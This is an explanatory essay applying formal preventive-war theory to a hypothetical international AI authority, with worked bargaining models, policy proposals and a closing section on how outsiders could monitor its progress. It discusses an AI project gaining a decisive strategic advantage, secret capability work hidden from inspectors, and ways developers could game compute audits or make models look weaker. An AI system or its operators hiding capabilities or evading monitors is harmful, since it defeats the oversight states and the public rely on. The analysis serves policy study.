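# Preventive war against a rising international AI authority

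## What an AI authority would be, and why states might fear its rise

An international AI authority would be a body through which several states control the most capable AI systems. It might be the only organisation that builds these systems, or it might have the power to forbid everyone else from building them. No body has such powers as of December 2026. People who want one mostly want it for safety, because companies and governments racing to build stronger AI have little reason to stop and check what they have built.

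An AI authority strong enough to stop everyone else's dangerous AI might grow strong enough to ignore the states that set it up, and no promise it made at its founding would bind it then. States that saw this coming might attack the authority, or dismantle it, while they still could. Political scientists call such a war preventive and have a developed theory of when one happens. It is less settled how far that theory applies to an AI authority. Nobody has fought a war over one, so the evidence consists of formal models, the record of older rivalries (above all nuclear ones), and recent writing about competition between states over AI.

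### Where the proposals stand

The United Nations already has two AI bodies, a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 to assess evidence and help countries agree, as Stokel-Walker explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), and neither can order anyone to do anything. On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, which would include shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He also called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", meaning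 a transfer from states to a small number of companies. On that view an international body is the remedy, and states might come to fear it only after it has succeeded.

More than 20 countries and the European Commission had gone somewhat further in September. Their leaders and ministers asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Germany and Canada signed, but the United States and China did not. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From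 the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves only to a narrow deal on AI incidents. Even governments that favour cooperation are wary of giving one body all the responsibility. No state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

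The companies that build the strongest models have been more supportive of the idea than the US government has. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for an international organisation that would coordinate leading AI efforts and allow "slowing frontier development when needed". Its rival Anthropic had said something similar the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The last step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, though Amodei questions how far that is possible and how well anyone could check compliance.

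### Which kinds of authority could grow dominant

What would make an authority dangerous to states is AI that they lack. Rules alone do not give it that.

An inspectorate is roughly what the September signatories described. It would write standards and check whether developers keep them. Its members would impose the penalties. They might, for instance, open their markets only to developers that comply, an idea in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* from IDAIS, an international group of scientists. An inspectorate would not need to own any frontier models. Its more likely failing is weakness. Inspectors can walk round an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see very little of the AI training inside data centres, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in a report on an international forum proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

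A body with the power to forbid training would be stronger. Campaigners for an AI treaty have suggested a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowered over time as better algorithms get more out of the same machines. If the cap holds for everybody, including the authority, then the authority does not pull ahead and has only the power of the members who enforce the cap. The trouble starts with exemptions. An authority might keep stronger AI than it allows others, to catch cheats or to do safety research, or it might let its leading member exceed the cap. The same campaigners paired their cap with a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. If members ever let such a laboratory work above the cap, they would in effect have created a monopoly.

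In a joint project, member states build the most capable AI together and nobody else may build it. The project therefore has a monopoly from the start, much as an international owner of atomic energy would have had under the Baruch Plan of 1946. Proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The group's own plan is modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would make the day-to-day decisions, and other members would influence a small number of decisions. Another note in the series would limit the restrictions to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular the ability to do AI research. This would be easier on industry but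 would change the balance of power less than it might appear, because AI that improves AI could put its owner too far ahead for others to catch up.

The September signatories want states to convene once AI crosses certain thresholds. A further note from Forethought describes a scenario in which the United States pauses its own frontier development for a month at such a point while countries draft treaties. States that waited until then to design an authority would be negotiating while power was already shifting.

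### How the first builder might end up governing

The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, both of Forethought, make the case that a joint project could become more powerful than its founders. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), they argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a world government without anyone having planned it. Most people take AGI to mean AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person.

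MacAskill and Hadshar assume that the builders can get an AI to follow the goals they give it. Somebody must then choose those goals, and the obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the last word, including when the AI's written principles are unclear or somebody wants to amend them. By default, then, the board controls the AGI and every later system the project builds. An intelligence explosion follows, a run of very fast progress in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If it goes far enough, it produces superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine such a project automating 99 percent or more of the economy, raising an army very quickly, or disarming other powers without bloodshed,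 though they call this speculative. The project would give power back only if it chose to, for example by handing political leaders the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and allow whoever holds them to run it.

By their account, the likelihood of this depends on how fast the explosion goes, how long it lasts and how far one project can manage it without help from others. They say only that nobody can rule out the extreme case. More recently, Amodei, who runs one of the companies concerned, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He describes the same thing starting across the industry, which if anything counts against one project leaving the rest behind. A monopoly authority would remove the competitors by design, so its founders would create the single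 dominant project that today's AI industry lacks.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of AI project to end up governing, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can seize it. A government's project has no higher authority over it, but other countries could still gain access to the weights by threatening war or threatening to withhold parts that chipmaking depends on. Those threats work less well against a multilateral project, because a coalition has more force of its own, might contain the entire chip supply chain and leaves fewer potential enemies outside it.

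Yet they favour a multilateral project, because they fear a lone autocrat more than a coalition without rivals. In their example, any one leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. This calculation holds only if the leaders' intentions are independent of one another and all four have a real say. Under the Intelsat-style plan, one country would run the project day to day, so the number who must agree could be closer to one.

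MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies, and they list eight countries as the most likely to take part: the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Only two of those have nuclear weapons. The world's other seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia and China, would begin as outsiders, though the coalition might later admit some of them. The prospect of a world government, they write, makes excluded countries more likely to take drastic action to prevent it, and they name theft of model weights, short-cuts on safety and "kinetic strikes", meaning physical attacks. They propose offering outsiders large benefits and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty, while still giving authoritarian countries little formal power over it. They do not work out what would make the reassurance credible. The note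 is work in progress and they hold its conclusions weakly, but this gap is serious because a project with a decisive advantage could go back on any reassurance it had given.

### Preventive war and promises that do not bind

A state starts a preventive war to avoid an expected loss of relative power, when no attack by the other side is imminent. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and tries to strike first. Governments that start preventive wars tend to call them preemptive, as the Bush administration did with Iraq in 2003.

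Many preventive wars arise from what theorists call a commitment problem. Two sides have a bargain that both would prefer to war, but it fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so.

Suppose Anna and Tom rent a flat together on a joint lease. Next month the landlord will put the lease in Tom's name alone, and Tom will then be able to evict Anna whenever he likes. He sincerely promises never to do it, but Anna knows that people change and that she will have no claim on the flat once her name is off the lease. Today she can still give notice and end the tenancy for both of them. She may do so even though they would both lose a home they like. Giving notice now would be preventive, whereas it would be preemptive if she came home to find her boxes in the hall and changed the locks that evening. The arrangement can break down even if Tom is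 honest and a good friend, because nothing will hold him to his promise once the lease is his.

The UN Charter bars states from using force against the territory or independence of other states except in self-defence against an armed attack, so most lawyers regard a preventive war as illegal unless the Security Council authorises it to meet a threat to the peace. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto that authorisation.

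### Why an authority is not just another rising rival

Theories of preventive war usually concern a rising state and a declining one, each with its own territory, army and government. They fit an international AI authority poorly, because the states that might attack it may have founded it, and may also fund it, host its machines and sit on its board. Those states probably know more about it than a government knows about a foreign rival's weapons programme. They can also weaken it without going to war, by withholding money, cutting off electricity or sending police into a building on their own soil. Unlike a rival state, the authority might also be dissolved by a vote.

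Outsiders have none of these levers. The authority's machines stand on some country's land, so an outsider that bombs them attacks that country and risks retaliation from it and its allies, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

It may also be unclear whose power is rising. If one leading member runs the authority, as the United States would under the Intelsat-style plan, outsiders will see the authority as an extension of that member's power and will treat an attack on the project as an attack on a great power. The junior members would be partners in the project but also vulnerable to it. If no member runs the authority, all of them will lose power relative to whoever directs its AI, which could be the board or a few officials. An attack by members on such an authority would resemble the suppression of a coup more than a war between states.

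States can also avoid the threat by never creating the authority, an option they don't have with a growing neighbour. Fear of the authority may lead governments to refuse to create it, years before any fighting. Kratsios's warning against global governance was such a refusal, whatever its motive. But a refusal binds only the state that makes it. Eight democracies could set up a joint project without asking China or Russia, which would then have to choose between living with it and acting early. Would they really attack, given the damage a war would do to them? And what would the authority have to be like for them not to need to?

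## How a shift in power can make attack rational even when both sides lose by war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that know how destructive it will be should be able to agree on something better. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) built a theory of war on the question of why they fight anyway. He argued that an explanation must show why the two sides failed to settle beforehand, and not only why war looked worthwhile to the leaders who began it, which scholars had often thought enough.

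His example is two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each of them ($50 − $20). Neither will accept less than that, but any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight would. Such splits exist because fighting would cost them $40 in total.

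A peaceful bargain works only if the prize can be split, and command of the world's strongest AI may not look divisible. Fearon answers that states can compensate each other with something else, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war is itself a kind of lottery, so both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and no destruction. But nobody can make the loser of the draw accept the result.

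That leaves two kinds of explanation. Governments may misjudge each other, because each knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and can gain by bluffing. Or they may see the situation clearly and face a commitment problem. Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on the first explanation. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and it moved towards war as it became more certain of them.

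### How a coming power shift removes the bargain

Fearon modeled preventive war as repeated bargaining between two states. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war increases between the first period and the second. Both states know from the start that the rising state will demand as much as the other will accept from then on. The rising state can try to compensate by conceding everything in the first period, but that concession covers only one period. If the declining state expects to lose a lot of power relative to the harm a war would do to it, the concession is not enough and it attacks.

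In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects the other side to attack. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. In the same way, states would have a reason to strike an AI authority if it were to become strong enough to set terms they could not refuse, even if it was not warlike and planned no attack.

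Germany's leaders took serious risks in July 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not claim that this fear produced the war by itself. Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would stand aside, so misjudgement also contributed. A more recent article, *Putin's Preventive War*, finds Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine consistent with the same logic, though this does not show that the logic caused the invasion.

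The declining state also has a commitment problem. Fearon points out that if it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to fight now. But both sides know that once its opponent is stronger, it will do better by giving in than by fighting.

Powell turned the argument into a general condition. The rising side has two things to offer: the whole of this period's stake, and whatever others can trust it to hand over later. It will never settle later for less than it could then get by fighting, so nobody will believe an offer that leaves it with less. War follows if the two together are worth less to the declining side than fighting now. In symbols, war is certain when

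δM(next) − M(now) > B − [M(now) + N(now)]

Here M is what the rising side could secure by fighting, N is what the declining side could secure, and B is the value of the whole stake, present and future. The discount factor δ is the weight both sides give to next period's benefits relative to this period's. The left-hand side is the increase in what the rising side could secure by fighting. The right-hand side is the surplus that peace saves, which is what remains of the whole stake after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting.

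The condition also applies beyond wars between states. Powell showed in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) that one mechanism underlies models of revolutions, civil wars and other costly conflicts. The condition covers preemptive attacks too. A government that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and if striking first is a large enough advantage, the decision to negotiate shifts power to the opponent.

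### The arithmetic for an AI authority

A simplified version of the model needs only two quantities, the discount factor and the states' fighting value. Suppose the states and the authority dispute a stake worth 1 in every period, which stands for everything they might quarrel over, such as money, territory and the right to decide who may use AI for what. War settles the division for good. The states' fighting value, w, is the share of the stake they can expect in each period from then on if they fight, after the costs of the war. The authority makes the offers, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, so in every later period it concedes just enough to stop the states from fighting, which is the value of w at that time.

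A stream of 1 per period is worth 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−δ). Fighting now is therefore worth w(now)/(1−δ) to the states. If they hold off, the most they can get is the whole stake today and then, from the next period, a stream worth w(next)/(1−δ), which they discount once because it starts a period later. Peace needs

1 + δw(next)/(1−δ) ≥ w(now)/(1−δ)

Multiplying by 1−δ and rearranging gives

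1 − w(next) ≤ [1 − w(now)]/δ

The states' shortfall, 1 − w, is the part of the stake that they cannot expect to win by fighting. If it grows by a factor of more than 1/δ per period, no concession out of the current stake can keep the peace.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how tight the limit is. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the stake is worth 10 in total. The states have a 0.6 chance of winning, and war would reduce their payoff by 0.1 of the stake per period. Their fighting value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. Next period the authority will become so strong that w falls to 0. The best peace is then worth only 1, because the states would get the whole stake for one period and nothing afterwards, so they attack.

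The states attack even though both sides would prefer some deals to war. If war would also reduce the authority's payoff by 0.1 per period, it would get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per period by fighting, so both sides would do better with any permanent split that gave the states between 0.5 and 0.7. The authority would sign such a deal today, but a period later it would have no reason to keep it.

Powell's condition leads to the same result. Suppose the states' chance of winning drops to 0.1, which equals their cost of war, so w falls to 0. The authority could then secure 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period by fighting, a stream worth 8, compared with 3 before the shift. Its discounted gain, 0.9 × 8 − 3 = 4.2, exceeds the surplus from peace, 10 − 3 − 5 = 2.

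The states could accept the same fall if it took longer. Their shortfall has to double, from 0.5 to 1, which takes at least seven periods at a growth rate of about 11 percent per period. On the fastest path that avoids war, the authority gives the states the entire stake for six periods, 0.59 of it in the seventh, and nothing after that. With discounting, these shares are worth 5, exactly what the states could have had by fighting, so the early gains compensate them for ending up with nothing.

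Nobody has measured w or δ for a real government, so the numbers are no use for prediction, but they show that the speed of the shift matters as much as its size. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war and attributes this more to commitment problems than to bluffing. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, though this reasoning fits a preventive one.

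### Why patience makes attack more likely

Patience usually helps people cooperate because victims can punish a cheat later. A shopkeeper who wants customers to come back next year, for example, won't cheat them today. In this model, states cannot punish the authority once it is dominant, so that reasoning doesn't apply.

Peace mainly offers them one very good period before the shift. Impatient states value that period highly, but patient states care much more about the long run, and they can secure a share of it only by fighting. The table repeats the example, in which w falls from 0.5 to 0, for three discount factors.

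| Discount factor (δ) | Value of fighting now | Best peace if w falls at once | Periods needed for a peaceful fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1 | 69 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the states are indifferent, and a sudden shift need not cause war. With a factor of 0.99, they would need 69 periods to avoid it. By this reasoning, a leader who thinks only as far as the next election is less likely to attack than one who worries about the country's place in the next century.

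Bargaining more often doesn't help. If δ is 0.9 per year, the fall must take about six and a half years. If the two sides renegotiate monthly, δ is about 0.991 per month and the fall must take 79 months, which is the same length of time. An intelligence explosion of the kind MacAskill and Hadshar worry about could be over much sooner.

The stake may also grow. If AI makes it ten times larger from the next period onwards, and the winner of a war inherits the larger stake, fighting now is worth 45.5, while the best peace is still worth 1. The growth has the same effect as greater patience, because it puts more of the total value in the future.

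If war prevents the growth, the winner gets less and has less reason to attack. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) models this for trade. A rising state can deliberately keep trade barriers that shrink the market in dispute, and a war would make those barriers permanent. The declining state may then prefer to wait for the larger market that peace will bring. An AI authority might be protected in a similar way if an attack would wreck its machines and scatter its staff, since the attackers would capture little. But waiting is worthwhile only if the declining state can still claim a decent share later. In the example it can claim nothing later, so it would attack for the old stake alone, because 5 is still more than 1.

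### How far the costs of war protect peace

If war would cost the states more than they could hope to win, w is zero or less and they do not attack, however quickly they are losing ground. Lower costs deter them less than one might expect. In the example, w is about to fall from 0.5 to 0. For the states to stay peaceful, fighting now would have to be worth no more than 1, so w today would have to be 0.1 or less. With a 0.6 chance of winning, war would have to cost them at least half the stake in every future period, five times the example's figure.

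Higher war costs do even less to prevent war if the states would still have some chance of winning later. Suppose their chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3. When war costs 0.1 per period, fighting now is worth 5 and the best peace is worth 2.8, a gap of 2.2. Doubling the cost reduces these values to 4 and 1.9, a gap of 2.1. The higher cost makes war less attractive now, but it also makes a later war less attractive, so the authority can offer the states less then.

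How large a sudden fall the states can accept depends on who collects the savings from peace. In the simple version, the authority collects all of them because it makes the offers. In Powell's analysis of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers and keeps the savings. If war costs each side 0.1 per period, peace saves 0.2 per period. If the states could claim all of it, the best peace after a sudden fall to 0 would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8. That is still less than the 5 they would get by attacking, but they could now accept a sudden fall from 0.5 to 0.25. When the authority collects the savings, they can accept a fall in w only to 0.44 in one period.

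The difference is even greater for extremely patient states. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction d of the stake, and a sudden shift causes a preventive war only if the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than d/(1−d). If d is a tenth, this threshold is about 11 percentage points. If d is a half, it is 100 points, which no shift can exceed, so a sufficiently destructive war rules out preventive attack. When the rising side makes the offers, an extremely patient state with any positive expected payoff from war cannot accept even a small sudden fall in that payoff. A dominant authority would probably set the terms, so this more pessimistic version seems the better guide.

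Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, possibly after a delay. In the example, suppose w falls from 0.5 to 0.25 next period and to 0 the period after. Neither step meets Powell's condition on its own, but together they make attack rational, even if the states keep all the savings from peace. The most the states can get from peace is 1 today, 0.9 for the next period's stake and 1.62 for everything afterwards. That totals 3.52, while fighting now is worth 5. War may be delayed because states may accept good payments while the shift is slow and attack just before it speeds up.

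### What changes when the assumptions do

The simple version assumes a single attacker that is clear about what it wants. A real authority would face many states and have to keep each of them from attacking. If three of them could each expect 0.35 of the stake by attacking alone, together they would want 1.05, which is more than the whole stake, so no division could satisfy them all. But a war that stopped the authority would benefit every state that feared it, including those that stayed out, so each may wait for another to fight.

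Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that its country as a whole would avoid. Suppose a country has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the stake. The country as a whole would settle for 54 percent. But suppose also that whoever is in office keeps 80 percent of what the country gets, and that the ruling faction has an even chance of staying in office in peacetime but a 90 percent chance after a victory. That faction will hold out for about 80 percent of the stake, while the other side would rather fight than give up more than 64 percent. In this illustrative case, the two countries fight because power can shift between factions at home, even though the balance of power between the countries stays the same.

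The simple version also assumes that war settles the matter permanently, which makes the case for attack look stronger than it is. If a strike only delayed the authority, the states would suffer the losses of war and then face the same choice again.

In the simple version, states spend nothing to keep the peace. Powell describes a separate route to war when staying safe is expensive. A state that must maintain large forces indefinitely may prefer a single war that removes its rival and lets it disarm. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. States that tried to keep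 up with an AI authority, by arming or by running their own AI programmes, might face similar costs.

Nobody enforces agreements in the model. Fearon compares two states that both fear a first strike to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. An effective sheriff would solve their problem. This solution is awkward to apply to an AI authority, because its founders may intend it to be the sheriff. An outside guarantor could hold the authority to a permanent split, but only if the guarantor could still coerce it after the power shift.

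The cap on concessions contributes more to war than any other assumption. The authority can give up at most the current stake, worth 1, but buying off the states would take 5. It might borrow the other 4. Liu and Wen mention research in which access to capital markets solves the commitment problem. But a lender would face the same problem as the states, because the authority would soon be too strong for anyone to make it repay. Liu and Wen also mention a model in which the declining state uses low-level conflict to slow the shift. Against an AI authority, this might mean sabotage or a blockade of chips, which would give the authority more time to make concessions.

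Better still, the authority could hand over lasting assets, such as land, factories or a large fund. These would keep producing benefits in later periods, so their value today could easily exceed one period's stake. But they would reassure the states only if the authority could not take them back, and an authority with a decisive strategic advantage probably could.

The authority might do better to hand over part of its power. In Fearon's model, a rising state can have good reason to give away some sources of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, in this way. An AI authority could give its members chips, place its data centres under their control or let them hold copies of its model weights. In the example, it would have to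 give enough to keep their fighting value at 0.44 or above in the next period, and after that it would still have to slow any further decline.

Transfers of power can cause the same problem in reverse, because the side that receives them can use its new strength to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. Fearon adds that such transfers can lead to war only when the two sides cannot make them in small enough pieces. If each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, they can keep adjusting without a fight. Powell gives a mountain pass as an example of an asset that changes the odds all at once.

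Chips are easy to hand over a few at a time. Model weights, like the mountain pass, are harder to hand over gradually because one copy gives its holder the whole system, though running it at scale still takes chips. A member with both weights and chips could also run the system without the authority's safety checks, which would defeat the authority's main purpose.

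## What states could see of the authority's growing power

In the examples so far, both sides know when the power shift will come and how large it will be. Governments watching a real AI authority would have to estimate the shift's timing and size from incomplete evidence. If they guessed wrong, they might attack an authority that was no threat to them, or wait until an attack was useless.

### How much risk of sudden dominance states would accept

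Take the same states as before, with a fighting value of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, so that fighting now is worth 5. This time nobody knows when the authority will become dominant. In each period there is a chance p that it will have done so by the next, in which case w falls to 0 and the states get nothing more. Otherwise they are back where they started, and the authority again offers them just enough to prevent a war, which is worth 5. By waiting, they can therefore get at most the whole stake today plus 0.9 × (1 − p) × 5. This comes to 5 or more only if p is no higher than 1/9, or about 11 percent. In general, peace needs

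p ≤ (1−δ)(1−w)/(δw)

Patient states accept far less risk. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, the limit is about 1 percent per period. States that could gain less by fighting accept more risk. If w were 0.25 and δ stayed at 0.9, the limit would be 33 percent.

The authority would have to compensate the states in advance for the risk that it becomes dominant. If it could never become dominant, giving them half the stake in each period would keep them peaceful. With a 5 percent chance of becoming dominant in each period, it must give them 72.5 percent of the stake, and at 11 percent it must give them the whole stake in every period until it becomes dominant. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe derive a condition for war over a nuclear programme that might succeed in any period. Their condition gives the same limit if success would leave the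 watching state with nothing.

Real governments might be slower to attack, because they would not know p and would have to infer it from past trends. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a formal study of states that estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities, finds that commitment problems still cause war, but less often than standard models predict. With AI, states that extrapolate from slow years will be late to notice an acceleration, so they could stay calm for a while and become alarmed later.

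### Hidden work and mistaken wars

If states could see everything the authority did and could strike in time, it would have little reason to seek dominance, because they would attack before it succeeded. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that the threat of such an attack keeps the peace when investments in military power are perfectly transparent. A state that can hide its investments may be tempted to complete them before its rivals can respond. The rivals know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

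The earlier calculation suggests that states might need little evidence to attack. Suppose they suspect the authority of secret work that would make it dominant by the next period. They attack once they think this more than 11 percent likely, and at that threshold eight out of nine attacks would hit an authority that was doing no such work. A denial would not help the states tell whether the authority was innocent, since a guilty one would deny the charge too.

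Bas and Coe add the passage of time, with a model in which a nuclear programme must complete two stages. The state watching it sometimes learns which stage it has reached but often learns nothing. If the second stage is close enough to success to justify a war, the watching state attacks when it learns that the programme has reached it. It may also attack after learning nothing for long enough, because its suspicion grows. Such a war can be a mistake, since the programme may have been stuck in the first stage all along. With luck, a programme can also finish before anyone notices.

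For an AI authority, the first hurdle might be AI that can do AI research without human help, and the second might be turning that into a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the authority has a 20 percent chance per period of clearing the first, and can try the second as soon as it has. These numbers are only illustrative, but the speed of the second step turns out to matter a great deal:

- If the second step is slow, with a 10 percent chance per period, the states are 80 percent sure after ten silent periods that the authority has cleared the first hurdle, and they go on becoming surer. But the chance of dominance in any one period never exceeds 10 percent, so they can wait.
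- If the second step is fast, with a 50 percent chance per period, the states are never more than 25 percent sure. An authority that had cleared the first hurdle would probably have cleared the second too, and they would know. Yet the chance of dominance starts at 10 percent and rises to 14 percent after a single silent period, which is over the limit. They attack then, although there is an 89 percent chance that the authority is still at the first hurdle.

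A very fast intelligence explosion would give states reason to act early and on weak evidence. If the explosion were slow, they could tolerate even an authority they were sure was coming.

Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns of success immediately, for example from a nuclear test. AI has no equivalent, and an authority might be dominant for some time before anyone outside realised it. The hurdles before that point are also poorly defined. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses whether China would attack American AI projects to stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The most obvious red line would be AI that speeds up its own development, but this happens by degrees, and the leading country could add computing power in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Delaney also gives the counterargument that vague red lines can still deter.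 Russia, for example, is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft.

### Members as a dictator's allies

Member governments would also have the problem that they had put the authority in power themselves. Dictators' allies are in a similar position. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a ruler who shares power with a coalition and can use his position to take more of it. His allies see only imperfect signs of what he is doing. They can threaten a coup to deter him, but only while a coup might succeed. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested as long as that threat is credible, and established once it is not.

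| Svolik's model | An AI authority |
|---|---|
| A ruler governs with allies who could overthrow him | A board or leading member runs the AI, and other members could still shut it down |
| He quietly takes more than his agreed share of power | The board or leading member builds stronger AI than it reports, or moves chips to secret work |
| His allies see noisy signals | Members see audits, electricity use and the occasional leak from staff |
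| They threaten a coup, and may carry it out on poor evidence | They threaten to stop the money, cut the power or seize the data centres |
| He becomes established, and no coup can succeed | The authority gains a decisive strategic advantage |

The comparison suggests that members would be most dangerous to the authority in its early years, when they could still remove its leadership and would know that the chance was passing. It also suggests that members might remove an honest leadership over a false alarm, because they could not safely wait for proof.

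A dictator usually gathers power over years, by promoting friends and dismissing rivals, and each step gives his allies another chance to notice. An authority might go from contested to established in one training run. The threat of a coup can also deter a dictator because he has chosen to grab power and can choose to stop. The authority's AI might become dominant through ordinary research without anyone on the board intending it, leaving nobody to deter. Removing the leadership might not help either, since their successors would control the same model weights. And a dictator's allies are all inside the regime, whereas outsiders would fear the authority without having anyone on its board.

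Regular councils and legislatures can help a dictator's allies monitor him. Boix and Svolik argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2009) that such institutions make power-sharing last, but only if the allies could credibly rebel. By the same reasoning, seats on the authority's board and rights of inspection would protect member states only while they could still act on what they learned.

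### What outsiders can see of AI progress

Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and need a great deal of electricity. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the computing power used for training moderately transparent. Once inspectors knew where the data centres were, an agreement could oblige operators to hand over logs of how they had used them. Special hardware could also confirm cryptographically how it had been used, without disclosing the details.

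Inspectors would find it much harder to see how much capability developers get from their chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A treaty covering only training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed them. In a LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, though another user replied that the strongest models may still have used more.

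Outsiders who overestimate how much hardware a known model used are also likely to underestimate what a small hidden cluster could do. But chips are still worth counting, since Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

OpenAI in November 2026 and Anthropic in December published a more direct measure of progress, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's progress on this measure over the past year or so. But the measure leaves out whatever later training adds, and a developer could cheat to make a model look weaker than it is. Larsen and colleagues point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z,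 which would have a high loss because it would predict ordinary text badly.

Even inspectors with very good access may be unsure what they have found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret much of it.

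Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide up their computing power. For states watching an authority, the division of computing power might be the most useful figure, because it would show whether the authority was using its chips to serve the public or to build stronger AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out how auditors could check such figures. It concludes that its basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If the authority owned most of the world's AI chips, an error of that size might be enough to hide a serious secret project.

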